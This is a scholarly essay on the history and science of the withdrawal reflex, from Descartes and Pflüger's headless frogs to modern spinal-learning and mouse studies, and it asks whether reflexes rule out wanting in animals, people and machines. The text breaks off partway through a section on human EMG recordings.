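# Reflex or intention: mechanistic explanations of withdrawal from heat, and what they imply for animals, people and machines

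## The claim about the hand and the fire

The withdrawal reflex is the movement of a limb away from something harmful, such as a hot surface, a pin or an electric shock. Physiologists also call it the flexion reflex or, in full, the nociceptive withdrawal reflex. It is the usual classroom example of a movement that nobody decides to make. A person touches a stove and notices the burn only after the hand has pulled back. One explanation is that sensors in the skin and a circuit in the spinal cord moved the hand, and that wanting to avoid a burn had no part in it. People proposed this explanation in outline before anyone knew about the spinal circuit. They have drawn large conclusions from it about animals, human action in general, and whether a machine could want anything.

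### The textbook circuit

Nerve endings in the skin called nociceptors respond to stimuli that damage tissue or threaten to. Two kinds of fibre carry most of their signals to the spinal cord: thinly insulated A-delta fibres and slower, uninsulated C fibres. Lumen Learning, a publisher of open textbooks, describes what happens next when someone touches a hot stove. The fibres enter the rear of the cord and connect with interneurons, cells that link other nerve cells. Some interneurons excite the motor neurons of flexor muscles such as the biceps, which bends the elbow. Others inhibit the motor neurons of the extensors, so that the triceps does not resist the bending. Another circuit in the cord keeps the flexor contracted for a while. The signal also travels to the brain, and once the person becomes aware of the heat, conscious decisions can take over.

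*Flexion Reflex Pathways* (Purves, Augustine and Fitzpatrick, 2001) points out that the pathway contains several synapses (junctions between nerve cells), so even this fast movement does not use a direct line from sensor to muscle. Purves, Augustine and Fitzpatrick add that the opposite limb extends while the hurt one bends, which helps a person who has stepped on something sharp to stay upright, and that the interneurons receive signals from the brain as well as from the skin. Normally only a harmful stimulus produces the withdrawal, but after damage to the pathways that descend from the brain, squeezing a limb can sometimes do it. So the intact brain affects how readily the circuit responds, even if the circuit needs no command from the brain to act.

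Popular versions tend to leave out the signals' path to the brain. *How do we react so fast*, from BBC Science Focus, says that the impulses "bypass your brain altogether", which cannot be quite right if the same signals also travel there. The caption to Macmillan's *A Spinal Reflex*, a figure in a psychology textbook, gives a more careful version: the hand can withdraw before the brain has produced any conscious pain. Recordings from muscles and brains can test this claim about timing.

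### Descartes's fire

A similar explanation is nearly four centuries old. In *Treatise on the Human Being*, René Descartes asks the reader to imagine a body that is only a statue or machine made of earth, built by God to resemble ours as closely as possible. Descartes worked on the treatise between 1629 and 1633. Lanska (2025) writes in *The Dynamic Pineal Gland in Text and Paratext* that Descartes then withheld it because the Roman Inquisition had condemned Galileo. It appeared only after his death, in Latin in 1662 and in French in 1664.

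The nerves of this imaginary body contain fine threads that run from the skin to the brain. The cavities of its brain hold "animal spirits", a very fine wind or flame that the body distils from its blood. Descartes then puts a fire near the foot and goes through what follows:

1. The fast-moving particles of the fire push against the skin of the foot and displace it.
2. The skin pulls a thread, and the thread opens a pore in the brain at its other end, much as a pull on a cord rings a distant bell.
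3. Animal spirits flow from a cavity in the brain through the open pore.
4. The spirits run into muscles. Some of these muscles draw the foot back, some turn the eyes and head towards the fire, and some bring the hands forward and bend the body to protect it.

The sequence involves no wish. Descartes compares the machine to the fountains in the royal gardens, where visitors step on certain flagstones and a statue of Diana retreats into the reeds, or a Neptune comes out and threatens them with his trident. Water and pipes alone move the statues. When God adds a rational soul, the soul sits in the brain like the keeper of the fountains at the control pit, who can start, stop or redirect the flow. The machine can't feel pain without a soul. If something pulls the threads so hard that they break, the resulting movement in the brain gives the soul occasion to feel pain.

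Descartes held that people have souls as well as bodily machinery, while animals are only machines. Historians call this doctrine about animals by its French name, *bête-machine*. Even without a soul, he wrote, his machine could imitate every movement that real people make, and he saw no reason to credit it with any principle of life beyond its blood and spirits. Not all his followers applied the doctrine consistently. Florentius Schuyl, the Dutch physician who edited the Latin edition, defended it in his preface but, as Lanska shows, also drew a goat's brain with a link to a soul.

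Descartes got almost all of the anatomy wrong, but it still matters that his pathway runs through the brain. Smith (2002), in *Lecturer's Précis*, calls it a description of "the spinal withdrawal reflex", as many people do, yet the thread ends in the brain and the spirits set out from there. The pathway also runs through the brain in Descartes's other famous case, the blink, which Clarac (2005), in *The History of Reflexes Part 1*, quotes from *The Passions of the Soul* (1649). When a friend thrusts a hand towards our eyes in fun, we shut them even though we know he will not hurt us. Descartes concludes that the soul does not close the eyes, since they close against its will, and attributes the blink to a movement in the brain that sends spirits to the eyelids.

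An explanation can therefore be mechanical without being spinal. Lumen Learning distinguishes spinal reflexes from cranial ones, in which the brain makes the connection, as when a person blinks because something touches the eye. So finding that the brain takes part in withdrawing a hand from heat does not by itself show that wanting takes part.

Reference works often credit Descartes with the idea of the reflex; StatPearls' *Physiology, Withdrawal Response*, for example, dates the first known definition to 1649. The French philosopher Georges Canguilhem disputed this in a 1955 book, and Schmidgen's *Concepts have a life of their own* sets out his argument in detail. Canguilhem held that a concept requires a phenomenon, a word, and a definition that connects them. Descartes described the phenomenon, in the blink, but did not use the word for it. Elsewhere in the *Passions* he writes of "reflected"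 spirits, but there he is discussing behaviour much more complex than a reflex, and he never gives the definition. His physiology also gave him little reason to, since it describes a tug going in, as on a bell-rope, and a flow coming out, as of air into an organ pipe, with nothing reflected. A generation later, the English physician Thomas Willis likened the process to the reflection of light, used the word constantly, and explained it with the example of a tickle that makes one rub the skin. Canguilhem therefore credited Willis with the concept. This seems right, but Descartes still has a claim to being the first to explain a withdrawal without appeal to the will. Willis also routed the signal through the brain; physiologists located reflexes in the spinal cord only in the following century.

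### A cook with a hot dish

The meaning of "reflex" is less settled than textbooks suggest. Prochazka (2000) and four other researchers on the control of movement tried to agree on what "reflex" and "voluntary" mean, but could not, and published five separate answers. One of them, Gerald Loeb, defined a reflex as a triggered response that a person cannot voluntarily modify while it is under way. François Clarac wanted to keep the word for pathways with one synapse or very few, which would make withdrawal from heat a borderline case at best. John Rothwell proposed that a movement is voluntary to the extent that we can influence or interrupt it, whatever triggered it.

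A workable definition has to be looser than Clarac's. A reflex is a response that a stimulus produces through a fairly fixed nerve pathway, without needing a decision. Jerking a hand off a stove is the standard example. The word "fairly" is necessary because the spinal cord can select among withdrawing a limb, scratching and walking, as Berkowitz (2007) observes in *Spinal Interneurons That Are Selectively Activated during Fictive Flexion Reflex*.

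Suppose a cook lifts a dish from the oven with a cloth that is too thin. The nociceptors in her fingers fire, and her spinal cord and brain process the signals. This detection and processing of harmful stimuli is called nociception. Her fingers also hurt, and pain is this unpleasant experience, which may accompany nociception. When IASP, the International Association for the Study of Pain, revised its definition of pain in 2020, it added a note that nobody can infer pain solely from activity in sensory neurons. UCSF's *Nociception versus Pain* gives examples of each occurring without the other. A patient under general anaesthesia whose heart rate and blood pressure rise during surgery shows nociception without pain, while a patient with nerve pain after a stroke can have pain without nociception. In *Paradoxes weaken the International Association for the Study of Pain definition*, Cohen,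 Weisman and Quintner object that the definition requires a connection between pain and tissue damage and then allows exceptions, but they too distinguish being in pain from nociception.

When the cook puts the dish down on the nearest counter, we can begin to speak of wanting. Wanting is a state, not necessarily conscious, that favours an outcome and helps to select actions expected to bring it about. The cook wants relief for her fingers and expects putting the dish down to provide it. Her movement is also a goal-directed action if it depends on what she has learned about its outcome and on how much she values that outcome now. One could check whether she would look for another spot if she knew the counter would crack the dish, and whether she would still put it down if her fingers were cool. A habit, by contrast, is a learned response that a situation sets off whether or not the person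 still values the outcome, as when a cook reaches for the oven gloves in front of a cold oven.

Or perhaps she holds on to the dish, even though it hurts, until she reaches the six people at the table. Her nociceptors may be firing just as they would on the stove, but her hand stays closed. She is acting on an intention, which is a state of being set on doing something for the sake of an outcome. (Philosophers use "intentionality" for something else, the property of being about something.)

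Philosophers of action usually begin by excluding reflexes. McGinn, in *Action, Reaction, and Reflex*, describes the standard contrast between bodily movements "with no psychological intermediaries" and movements that beliefs and desires prompt. The cook's grip fits this contrast poorly, since something is presumably inhibiting a tendency to let go. Many researchers treat the ability to inhibit an impulsive action as a key marker of voluntary control. Haggard (2019) finds this marker difficult to apply, because in a weak sense it makes everything we could have withheld voluntary, and a scientist can observe only what a person did, not what she could have done instead. An experimenter using the hot dish would have to vary the cook's reasons for holding on and see whether the grip changed.

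### Four claims in one story

Someone who says of the hand on the stove that "it was only a reflex" may have any of these in mind:

- The circuit claim: a spinal circuit performs the withdrawal.
- The explanation claim: wanting adds nothing to the explanation of the withdrawal.
- The general claim: the same holds of all behaviour.
- The machine claim: machines therefore have no intentions, or have them as much as we do.

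The circuit claim is about physiology. It gains support if a spinal animal, one whose cord has been cut off from its brain by injury or surgery, still pulls a limb away from heat, or if an intact person's muscles respond too early for a signal to have gone up to the brain and back. It would be weakened if withdrawal disappeared without the brain. The spinal animal shows what the cord can do alone, but only timing in an intact body bears on whether the cord acted alone when the cook touched the stove.

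To test the explanation claim, an experimenter has to keep the heat constant and change what the person wants. If the withdrawal has the same threshold, speed and size whatever the person is trying to do, wanting adds nothing to the explanation. If trying to hold on changes the movement, wanting is part of why the hand moved when it did, even though the spinal cord produced the movement. Wanting could have this effect through the descending pathways that Purves and colleagues describe. A defender of the claim can reply that a descending signal is more nerve activity, and that "wanting" is just a name for it. That reply shifts the dispute from the spinal cord to whether a mechanical explanation competes with one in terms of wants, as Thomas Huxley supposed when he called animals conscious automata.

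The general claim, that everything is a reflex, goes furthest beyond the evidence that inspired it. Skinner (1931), in *The Concept of the Reflex in the Description of Behavior*, noted that theorists commonly extend the reflex to intact organisms. Yet most knowledge of reflexes, he wrote, came from people who worked only on "preparations", animals with the nervous system surgically reduced, and who never thought they were studying more than a subsidiary function. In 1863 the Russian physiologist Ivan Sechenov had extended the reflex to all movements of people and animals, arguing that they are chains of reflexes and that their apparent spontaneity is an illusion. But Prochazka points out that Sechenov's reflexes included learned responses and responses that involve choice. If the word covers choosing, the general claim no longer excludes wanting, and amounts only to the much weaker thesis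 that behaviour has causes in the nervous system and its history.

The general claim is worth disputing only if it means that wanting also explains nothing about the cook's walk to the table. One clear case of behaviour that changes with the value of its outcome would count heavily against the claim, so its defenders would have to explain away every apparent case. Clear cases are hard to find, however. Balleine (2019), in *The Meaning of Behavior*, warns that it is a complex task to establish from behaviour which psychological capacity an animal is using.

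The machine claim calls for evidence about machines, and its two halves need opposite premises. If being a mechanism rules out wanting, machines want nothing, but neither do people if the general claim is also true. If a mechanism can want things, we can't tell whether a machine wants anything just from the fact that it is a mechanism, which nobody doubted. We have to test whether it contains a state that favours an outcome and selects actions accordingly, both by changing the outcomes available to it and by looking inside. Prochazka comes close to the "as much as we do" half. He writes that complex software already looks intentional, "not to say malevolent", and that in something as complex as a brain the illusion of volition is so complete that it counts as the reality. That may be right, but complexity alone is a poor guide to wanting, since the weather is complex too.

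The circuit claim could be true, with the spinal cord performing every withdrawal from heat, while the other three claims are false. The explanation claim fails if the cook's determination to reach the table raises the temperature at which the spinal circuit opens her hand. The general claim fails if she would have put the dish down on hearing that the guests had gone home. The machine claim fails if some machines have states that work as intentions do while others, such as a kettle that switches itself off, have no such states. Descartes combined a mechanical account of the foot and the fire with a belief in a soul that could redirect the machinery at will. These two views were consistent, although he was wrong about the threads and very likely about the soul.

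## Experiments on animals with the brain removed or disconnected

Separating the spinal cord from the brain is the most direct way to find out what the cord can do by itself. Physiologists either destroy the brain, usually with a blunt needle (pithing), or cut the cord and study the parts of the body served by the cord below the cut. In the first half of the 19th century, the English physiologist Marshall Hall noted that a frog without a brain still wipes acid from its skin. He concluded that a signal passes from the skin through the cord to the muscles, and that the will takes no part. In 1853, the German physiologist Eduard Pflüger published experiments on brainless frogs that seemed to show more than Hall had described.

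### Pflüger's frog

Pflüger beheaded his frogs, while most later physiologists pithed theirs, and the experiment became a standard laboratory exercise. Klein (2016), in *The Curious Case of the Decapitated Frog*, gives the procedure as the textbooks of the period taught it:

1. The experimenter hangs the brainless frog from a hook and touches its thigh with filter paper dipped in acetic acid.
2. The frog wipes the acid away, and the experimenter notes which foot it uses.
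3. The experimenter rinses the frog in water and waits five minutes.
4. The experimenter amputates that foot and applies the acid to the thigh again.

The frog usually brings its other foot across to the thigh or rubs the thigh against a nearby surface, whereas we might expect a simple machine to wave its stump.

Others soon saw similar behaviour. In *Experiments in Reference to Section II. of a Paper* (1858), George Paton, a doctor in Canada West, described cutting a frog's spinal cord immediately behind the skull and removing everything in front of the cut. The frog stopped breathing. After it had rested in shallow water for some time, Paton touched its lower back with the point of a needle, first on the right and then on the left. Each time, the frog raised the hind foot on that side and passed its toes over the spot. It did the same when he touched its shoulders.

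Pflüger thought that the cord of such a frog was conscious. The English critic and physiologist George Henry Lewes, who repeated the experiments and added some of his own, preferred to speak of sensation and volition, but he defended much the same argument:

1. Purposive behaviour, in which an animal chooses a means to an end, is a mark of consciousness.
2. The headless frog behaves purposively.
3. So the headless frog is conscious, and as it has no brain, its spinal cord must be an organ of consciousness.

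A "mark" here is a reliable but not necessarily infallible sign. Klein compares it to a card in a library catalogue, which is good evidence that the book is on the shelf, even though a card occasionally stays in the catalogue after its book is gone.

### Lotze's explanation and Lewes's dilemma

The philosopher Rudolf Lotze quickly replied to Pflüger, suggesting that the frog had learned these responses before it was decapitated. An animal that has spent its life removing irritants from its skin may have acquired complicated reflexes for doing so, and these could still work mechanically without the brain. The apparent choice would then be a product of earlier training, and purposive behaviour would be poor evidence of consciousness.

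Brainless frogs also cope with situations they are unlikely to have met before. If an experimenter lays one on its back, holds a hind leg straight up and puts acid on it, the frog raises its other leg to the same odd position and wipes the acid off. This is good evidence against Lotze's idea that the frog repeats particular movements from its past, but it doesn't rule out every mechanical explanation. Inheritance or general experience could produce a circuit that directs a foot to wherever the irritation is. Lotze was probably right that the behaviour doesn't require a conscious spinal cord, though wrong about its source.

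The frog could also switch feet without anything in its spinal cord representing the outcome "no acid". Suppose that acid on the right thigh strongly excites the circuit for the right leg and weakly excites the circuit for the left. If the right foot removes the acid, the excitation stops. If that foot is missing, the acid keeps irritating the skin, and the excitation may build up and spread until the left leg moves. Pflüger's observation is consistent with this explanation but doesn't establish it.

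Lewes had a more general argument, which Klein calls the mechanist's dilemma. Lewes said, in effect, that he could find any outward sign of sensation and volition in a headless frog. Either the headless frog has sensation and volition, or we have no reason to attribute them to an intact frog or, presumably, to a person.

Lewes illustrated this with a frog whose spinal cord he had cut about halfway down the back. When he irritated the front of the animal, it crawled off on its front legs and dragged its hind legs behind it. When he put acid on the hind legs, they tried to crawl while the front legs lay still. Lewes argued that if the stillness of the hind legs in the first case proves that they had lost all voluntary power, as most people would say, then the stillness of the front legs in the second case proves that they had lost it too. He concluded that each segment of the cord has its own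 volitional centre.

This is clever, but there is other evidence besides stillness. A frog with its brain also does things when nobody is irritating it. Paton (1858), in *On the Perceptive Power of the Spinal Chord*, removed only the cerebral lobes from a frog, and it sat in a dish of shallow water for weeks, scarcely moving unless he touched it. When he did, it leapt, croaked and pushed the instrument away. Lewes at first counted spontaneous action as a sign of volition, but later dropped it because he thought an action we call spontaneous is only one whose stimulus is internal or unknown to us. That may always be true, but it doesn't explain why removing the lobes makes such actions so rare. His dilemma works only if we ignore spontaneous action, the sign that best distinguishes the two frogs.

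Thomas Huxley accepted the other side of the dilemma and used the frog to argue that consciousness does not move the body in any animal. William James thought in 1890 that neither side could win, because the continuity between cord and brain lets one "level up or level down". By the end of the century, most physiologists had sided with the mechanists. Klein argues that no experiment required this conclusion. Research into mechanical reflexes was producing more results, and physiologists who took it up also adopted its assumption that purposive movement needs no consciousness. In his 1911 laboratory manual, Walter Cannon told students, without citing evidence, that the frog was probably repeating movements from its earlier experience, the explanation Lotze had given.

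Klein seems right that these experiments could not settle whether the spinal cord is conscious. Whether a frog's cord wants anything is easier to settle, because wanting need not be conscious and the answer depends on what the cord does.

### How much of the brain was missing

Early reports often said only that the frog was "decapitated", which concealed a good deal of variation. A few of the most impressive feats belong to frogs that had probably kept much of their brains. Friedrich Goltz, a German physiologist, described a frog that swam up into an inverted jar, swam down again to get out from under it, and then rose to the surface. He also described one that hopped towards a window when he irritated its hind legs, and went round whatever he had put in the way. The hopping frog had lost only its cerebral hemispheres, the uppermost part of the brain. Later experimenters were more careful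 about where they cut, and Klein's account of their results gives roughly this picture:

| Parts removed | What the frog can still do | What it has lost |
|---|---|---|
| Cerebral hemispheres | See, swallow, jump, swim, balance | Spontaneous movement and feeding |
| Optic lobes as well | Jump | Fine control of balance |
| Cerebellum as well | Breathe, turn over when on its back, wipe off acid | Jumping |
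| Medulla oblongata (the lowest part of the brain) as well | Wipe off acid, with the other foot if necessary | Breathing and turning over |

The bottom row matters most for the circuit claim. William Rutherford reported in 1871 that Pflüger's experiment still works when the cut is made below the medulla, leaving the frog with only its spinal cord. The cord alone can therefore produce the change of foot, but the escape from the jar is not good evidence about the cord.

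### Frogs in slowly heated water

Goltz also used heat, and he thought the result was evidence against Pflüger. The biographical entry *Goltz, Friedrich Leopold* dates his "cooking test" to 1860, and his book on the frog's nerve centres, *Beiträge zur Lehre von den Functionen der Nervencentren des Frosches*, appeared in 1869. He put an intact frog and a brainless one in water and warmed it from about 17.5 °C to 56 °C in some ten minutes. The intact frog tried to escape when the water reached about 25 °C. The brainless frog stayed where it was until the heat killed it. Goltz reasoned that if the spinal cord could feel, the brainless frog should have tried to get out. A summary of the book in a medical bibliography credits him with showing that a frog without its brain has no memory or intelligence, and no volition except after stimulation.

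Lewes replied that the frog in the warming water may have lost only its sensitivity to temperature, since it still reacted when Goltz put acid on its skin. Michael Foster, an English physiologist, disagreed in a letter to *Nature*, *Effects of Temperature on Reflex Action* (Foster, 1873). He pointed out that even dilute sulphuric acid is a very strong stimulus, while gradually warmed water is a very slight one. His own frogs also reacted less to both chemicals and heat in the later stages of heating.

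Foster had also found that a brainless frog withdraws its leg from slowly heated water if only its toes are in it. In Goltz's experiment the whole frog was in the bath, so the heat reached the spinal cord as well as the skin, and the overheating cord may have stopped working before the signals from the skin became strong enough to move a leg. If so, the frog's stillness shows neither that it had no sensation nor that its cord had no circuit for withdrawing from heat. A hand on a stove is much more like Foster's experiment, since the heat is local and the spinal cord stays cool.

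Intact frogs try to escape from heat less reliably than Goltz's comparison suggested. In 1872 the physiologist Heinzmann heated intact frogs from between 21 and 23.5 °C to 38 or 39 °C, and several did not try to escape. He got this result when he raised the temperature by about a sixth of a degree a minute, but not when he raised it faster than about 0.3 °C a minute. One frog sat unrestrained on a bed of submerged moss and reached 39 °C without reacting. Another moved the front of its body at 38.5 °C, but by then heat had stiffened its hind legs. Fratscher reported similar results in 1875. Some modern biologists reject the popular claim that a frog will let itself be boiled, because frogs normally regulate their temperature by moving elsewhere.

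Much of the conflict comes from how fast the water was heated. Goltz raised the temperature by nearly 4 °C a minute, more than ten times the rate at which Heinzmann's frogs began to notice. So the brain makes a difference when the water warms at a moderate rate, but may make none when it warms very slowly. Crustaceans can also fail to react to slow heating. *Electrophysiological Investigation of Different Methods of Anesthesia in Lobster and Crayfish* (2016) reports that three lobsters and seven crayfish with intact nervous systems died without visible stress or movement as the water rose from 7 °C to 40 °C at about a degree a minute. An animal's failure to move away from slow heat is therefore weak evidence that it lacks the feeling a brain makes possible. The heat may have risen too gradually to trigger a response, or disabled the animal before it could move.

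### Sherrington's dogs and cats

Experiments on frogs show that the spinal cord can produce a useful movement without the brain. The English physiologist Charles Sherrington studied how it does so, working largely with dogs and cats whose spinal cords he had cut. He pinched or electrically stimulated a foot, or tickled the flank to produce the scratch reflex, and recorded the muscles that responded. He brought the results together in *The Integrative Action of the Nervous System* (1906).

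Sherrington began with latency, the delay between stimulus and movement. It was longer than the time a signal needs to travel along the nerves, and it shortened as the stimulus became stronger. He attributed the extra time to the junctions between cells in the cord. After-discharge was further evidence that the cord does more than pass a signal along. When a motor nerve is stimulated directly, the muscle relaxes soon after the stimulation stops, but in a reflex the muscle goes on contracting, and a strong stimulus prolongs the contraction.

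Sherrington also showed that the cord switches muscles off, as when it relaxes the extensors of a leg while the flexors pull the foot away. He called this reciprocal inhibition.

Sherrington's work on competition between reflexes bears most directly on wanting. Scratching and withdrawing a foot use many of the same muscles, and therefore many of the same motor neurons, which he called the final common path. A leg can't usefully do both at once. When he applied a harmful stimulus to the foot of a spinal dog that was scratching, the scratching stopped and the leg withdrew. One reflex replaced the other instead of blending with it into a useless movement, and reflexes to harmful stimuli usually displaced others.

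If an intact dog showed the same sequence, we might say that it cared more about its foot than about its itch. The spinal dog shows that a ranking of responses by urgency can exist in the wiring of the cord. The displacement of one response by another is therefore not enough evidence that a dog cares about its foot, though this doesn't show that intact dogs never do.

Sherrington called the simple reflex "a convenient, if not a probable, fiction". He argued that all parts of the nervous system are connected, and that probably no part ever reacts without affecting other parts and being affected by them. To study a reflex in isolation, the physiologist has to cut most of these connections or hold their influence constant. The result is informative, as a study of falling bodies in a vacuum is, but it does not follow that an intact animal works by adding such reflexes together.

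### Correcting for posture

In a 1980 study in *Science*, O. I. Fukson, M. B. Berkinblit and A. G. Feldman tested the old observation of the frog with its leg in the air. They studied spinal frogs that used a hind leg to wipe an irritant off a forelimb, and put the forelimb in different positions relative to the body. This moved the irritated patch of skin, so a fixed pattern of muscle contractions triggered from that patch would have missed. The frogs adjusted the movement and reached the irritant.

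The cord must therefore combine information about which patch of skin is irritated with information about where the limb carrying that patch is. This fills the gap in Lotze's explanation, because the frog doesn't need to have practised every posture if its cord can work out a target from signals about the position of its joints. It also means that accuracy isn't enough to infer intention, since a movement can be new, well aimed and suited to the circumstances and still come from a few centimetres of cord with no brain attached.

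Accuracy of this kind shows that the frog's spinal cord can guide the foot to the irritant, but not whether the cord would respond differently if reaching the irritant brought no benefit or caused harm. A test of wanting would have to vary those consequences.

### Learning without a brain

Nerve cords that learn provide a stronger case for something like wanting. In 1962 G. A. Horridge reported experiments on headless insects, including cockroaches. One insect received an electric shock to its leg whenever the leg dropped below a certain level. A second headless insect received the same shocks at the same moments, wherever its own leg was. In a later test, both insects were shocked whenever they lowered the leg, and the first kept its leg up better and received fewer shocks.

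The second insect makes the experiment persuasive, because shocks might make any leg stiffen or bend, and an experimenter with only the first insect could mistake this for learning. Both insects received identical shocks, so the difference between them must come from the relation between the leg's position and the shock. However, an insect's nerve cord has a cluster of nerve cells for each segment and is built quite differently from a spinal cord.

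James Grau and his colleagues found the same kind of learning in rats, in work published from 1998 onwards. They cut the spinal cord high in the back and shocked a hind leg whenever the rat extended it. Over about half an hour, the leg stayed bent for longer, which reduced the shocks. Rats that received the same shocks regardless of leg position did not learn this. They also learned poorly later, when the experimenters gave them control over the shocks, so uncontrollable shock had left a lasting effect on the cord itself.

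In 2024 a group led by Aya Takeoka reported in *Science* that it had identified some of the cells that let the mouse spinal cord learn without the brain. The mice's lower spinal cords had been disconnected from their brains, and a leg received a stimulus when it drooped. Mice that could control the stimulus held the leg higher within minutes, and still showed the effect the next day. By silencing particular classes of inhibitory cell, the group found that one class, in the dorsal (upper) part of the cord, was necessary for learning the new position. Another, the Renshaw cells, which inhibit motor neurons, was necessary for expressing it later.

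The behaviour of these cords depends on past outcomes, which can't be said of Pflüger's frog. This doesn't show that the cords want to avoid the shock, because habits also depend on past outcomes. The shocks could have strengthened the response of holding the leg up in a given situation without leaving any state that represents the absence of shock as a goal. The comparison with yoked animals, which receive the same shocks but can't control them, doesn't distinguish such a habit from a desire to avoid the shock. To distinguish them, an experimenter would have to change the value of the outcome after training, for example by making the shock harmless, and then see whether the leg dropped before the animal had any new experience of dropping it.

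The definition of wanting doesn't require it to happen in a brain, so we could reasonably say that a spinal cord that passed this test wants something.

### Anaesthesia and movement

Surgeons care whether patients move when cut. Anaesthetists measure the strength of an inhaled anaesthetic by the concentration in the lungs that keeps half of all subjects from moving in response to a painful stimulus. For a long time it was natural to assume that the drug prevented movement by making the brain unconscious.

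In the early 1990s, Ira Rampil and his colleagues used rats to test the assumption that anaesthetics keep animals still by acting on the brain. They removed the forebrain and found that the rats needed about the same concentration of anaesthetic as before. Rampil then cut the spinal cord off from the brain, and the concentration needed again hardly changed. If the assumption were correct, both operations should have changed it a great deal.

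Joseph Antognini and a colleague separated the blood supply of goats' heads from that of the rest of their bodies, so that they could deliver anaesthetic mainly to the brain. The goats then needed more than twice the usual concentration before they stopped moving. An ordinary dose therefore keeps an animal still largely because it reaches the spinal cord.

These results support the circuit claim in an unusual way, because the brains of Antognini's goats were still connected to their spinal cords. They also make whether a patient moves a poor indicator of whether the patient feels anything. An anaesthetised patient who pulls an arm away may feel nothing, and one who lies still may do so because the drug has acted on the spinal cord. But an anaesthetised brain works differently from the brain of a cook holding a hot dish, so we can't tell from these experiments how much the brain contributes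 when it is awake.

### Twenty milliseconds in the mouse

Older experiments could show that a spinal animal withdraws its foot, but not which nerve fibres were responsible, because pinching or heating the skin excites many kinds at once. Lezgiyeva, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fast-conducting mechanonociceptors uniquely engage reflexive and affective pain circuitry*, avoided this problem by using light. They bred mice in which one of ten types of sensory neuron carried a light-activated channel, then shone five-millisecond pulses of light on the animals' hind paws.

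Two types of neuron stood out, both fast A-delta neurons that normally respond to strong, potentially damaging pressure. A single flash made the mouse pull its paw away within 20 to 25 milliseconds. The mouse also shook the paw and jumped. Recordings from one of the two types showed that a flash triggered just one nerve impulse. The experimenters then cut the spinal cord in the middle of the back, above the part that serves the hind legs. The mice no longer reacted to a brush on the paw, but the flash still produced a fast withdrawal and some shaking, without the movements of the rest of the body. A circuit in the lower cord is therefore enough for the fast part of the response, but the full response also depends on the nervous system above the cut.

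This evidence applies less directly to a hot stove than it seems, because light replaced the natural stimulus and the two types of neuron respond mainly to force. In the hairless skin of the paw, one type hardly reacted to heat, and only about half the neurons of the other type did. When Lezgiyeva and colleagues destroyed most of both types, the mice reacted about 60 per cent less to a pinprick but avoided a floor at 46 °C as much as before. Stimulating neurons tuned to harmful heat produced a robust response, but these were slow C fibres, and the movement took 200 to 400 milliseconds to begin. Stimulating them still moved the paw after the cord had been cut, so the mouse's cord can also withdraw a paw in response to its heat-sensing fibres, although it takes longer than 20 milliseconds.

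An earlier study helps to explain where the time goes. Pincedé, Pollin and colleagues (2012), in *Psychophysics of a Nociceptive Test in the Mouse*, heated the tails of intact mice with a laser and filmed the temperature of the skin until the tail moved. The simple reaction time is misleading here, because it includes the time that the skin takes to get hot. Under a constant beam the rise in temperature goes with the square root of time, so the square of the rise increases steadily, at a rate α that depends on the power of the laser. If the tail moves after a delay L once the skin has reached the threshold, then

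(A − T₀)² = (T − T₀)² + Lα

where T₀ is the starting temperature of the skin, T the threshold and A the temperature at the moment of movement. The skin goes on heating during the delay, so A is higher than T, and more so with a stronger laser. By repeating the test at many powers and plotting the left-hand side against α, one gets a straight line whose slope is the delay and whose intercept gives the threshold.

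In one mouse, the delay grew by 1.7 milliseconds for each millimetre further down the tail. The signal therefore travelled at about 0.59 metres a second, which is slower than walking pace and typical of C fibres. At that speed, a signal from the middle of the tail, 115 millimetres from the cord, would take nearly a fifth of a second to arrive, or somewhat less because nerves conduct faster in the warm trunk of the body. Pincedé and colleagues call the remaining processing time in the nervous system "decisional" latency. They mean only the interval in which a network turns incoming signals into a command to the muscles, so the term is not evidence that the animal decides anything.

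Lezgiyeva and colleagues also tested whether the mice disliked the stimulation. They put each mouse in a two-sided chamber and lit one side from below. Mice avoided the light if it activated the fast A-delta neurons or the heat-sensing C fibres. They did not avoid it when it activated any of the other seven types tested this way, although activating several of these could make a mouse withdraw its paw modestly. Activating one of those several types still moved the paw after the spinal cord had been cut. A spinal reflex can therefore occur with no sign that the animal finds its cause unpleasant.

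This matters for the definition of "nociceptor". Lezgiyeva and colleagues trace the term to Sherrington, who defined it as a neuron that only harmful stimuli excite and whose activity accompanies pain. Their own definition requires avoidance as well as a protective movement, with good reason, since the movement alone is too little evidence that a neuron is a nociceptor. The same fast neurons that trigger the spinal withdrawal also connect directly to cells that project to the brain. In an intact mouse, one event in the skin therefore starts a reflex and, by another route, a process that leads the mouse to avoid the place where it happened.

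### What the cut removes

These experiments establish that the spinal cord is sufficient for withdrawal. It is also sufficient for behaviour that would be hard to predict from the textbook diagram, such as wiping with the other foot, aiming at a limb that has moved, and learning to keep a leg up. The experiments therefore support the circuit claim as a claim about what the cord can do.

It is harder to say what the cord does when the brain is attached. Cutting the cord removes the descending signals that affect how readily it responds. Reflexes below a fresh cut often disappear for a while, and when they return they may be stronger than before. The cord of a spinal animal has therefore changed, and a movement that it makes alone may be one that the brain would have started, delayed or prevented. So withdrawal in a spinal frog does not show that the brain is idle when an intact frog withdraws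 its foot.

The cord's flexibility also makes it harder to infer wanting from behaviour. Pflüger and Lewes were impressed that the frog switched to a different movement to achieve the same end, and many of us would be impressed by the same thing in a dog or a robot. But a circuit can do this if an irritant keeps exciting it until some movement removes the irritant. Either flexible behaviour does not require wanting, or a spinal cord can have a very simple kind of wanting. The acid experiments can't settle which is true, because none of them changed how worthwhile it was to remove the acid.

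## Recordings of withdrawal in people

Unlike a frog, a person can tell an experimenter whether something hurt and press a button on noticing it. Physiologists have therefore recorded withdrawal in people with intact nervous systems, as well as in people with injured spinal cords. These recordings bear on whether an intact person's muscles respond too early for the brain to have started the movement, and whether anything the person is thinking or doing alters the response. Work on spinal animals leaves both questions open.

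### Shocks in place of heat

Most of these experiments use electricity. The experimenter sticks electrodes over a muscle, often the tibialis anterior, which runs down the shin and pulls the foot up. She then sends a burst of brief shocks into the sole of the same foot and records the muscle's electrical activity as it contracts. This recording is an electromyogram, or EMG. She counts a response as a reflex if it stands out from the muscle's activity at rest, which she can express as

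z = (peak after the shock − average at rest) ÷ standard deviation at rest

Laboratories disagree about how large z has to be. Reeves, Thacker and colleagues required a value of about 10 (*Modulation of the nociceptive withdrawal reflex in walking is not changed*, 2026), whereas Thorell, Mahns and colleagues accepted values above 1 after inspecting each recording (*Experimental nerve block study on painful withdrawal reflex responses in humans*, 2024). The reflex threshold, the weakest stimulus that produces a reflex, depends partly on the value chosen.

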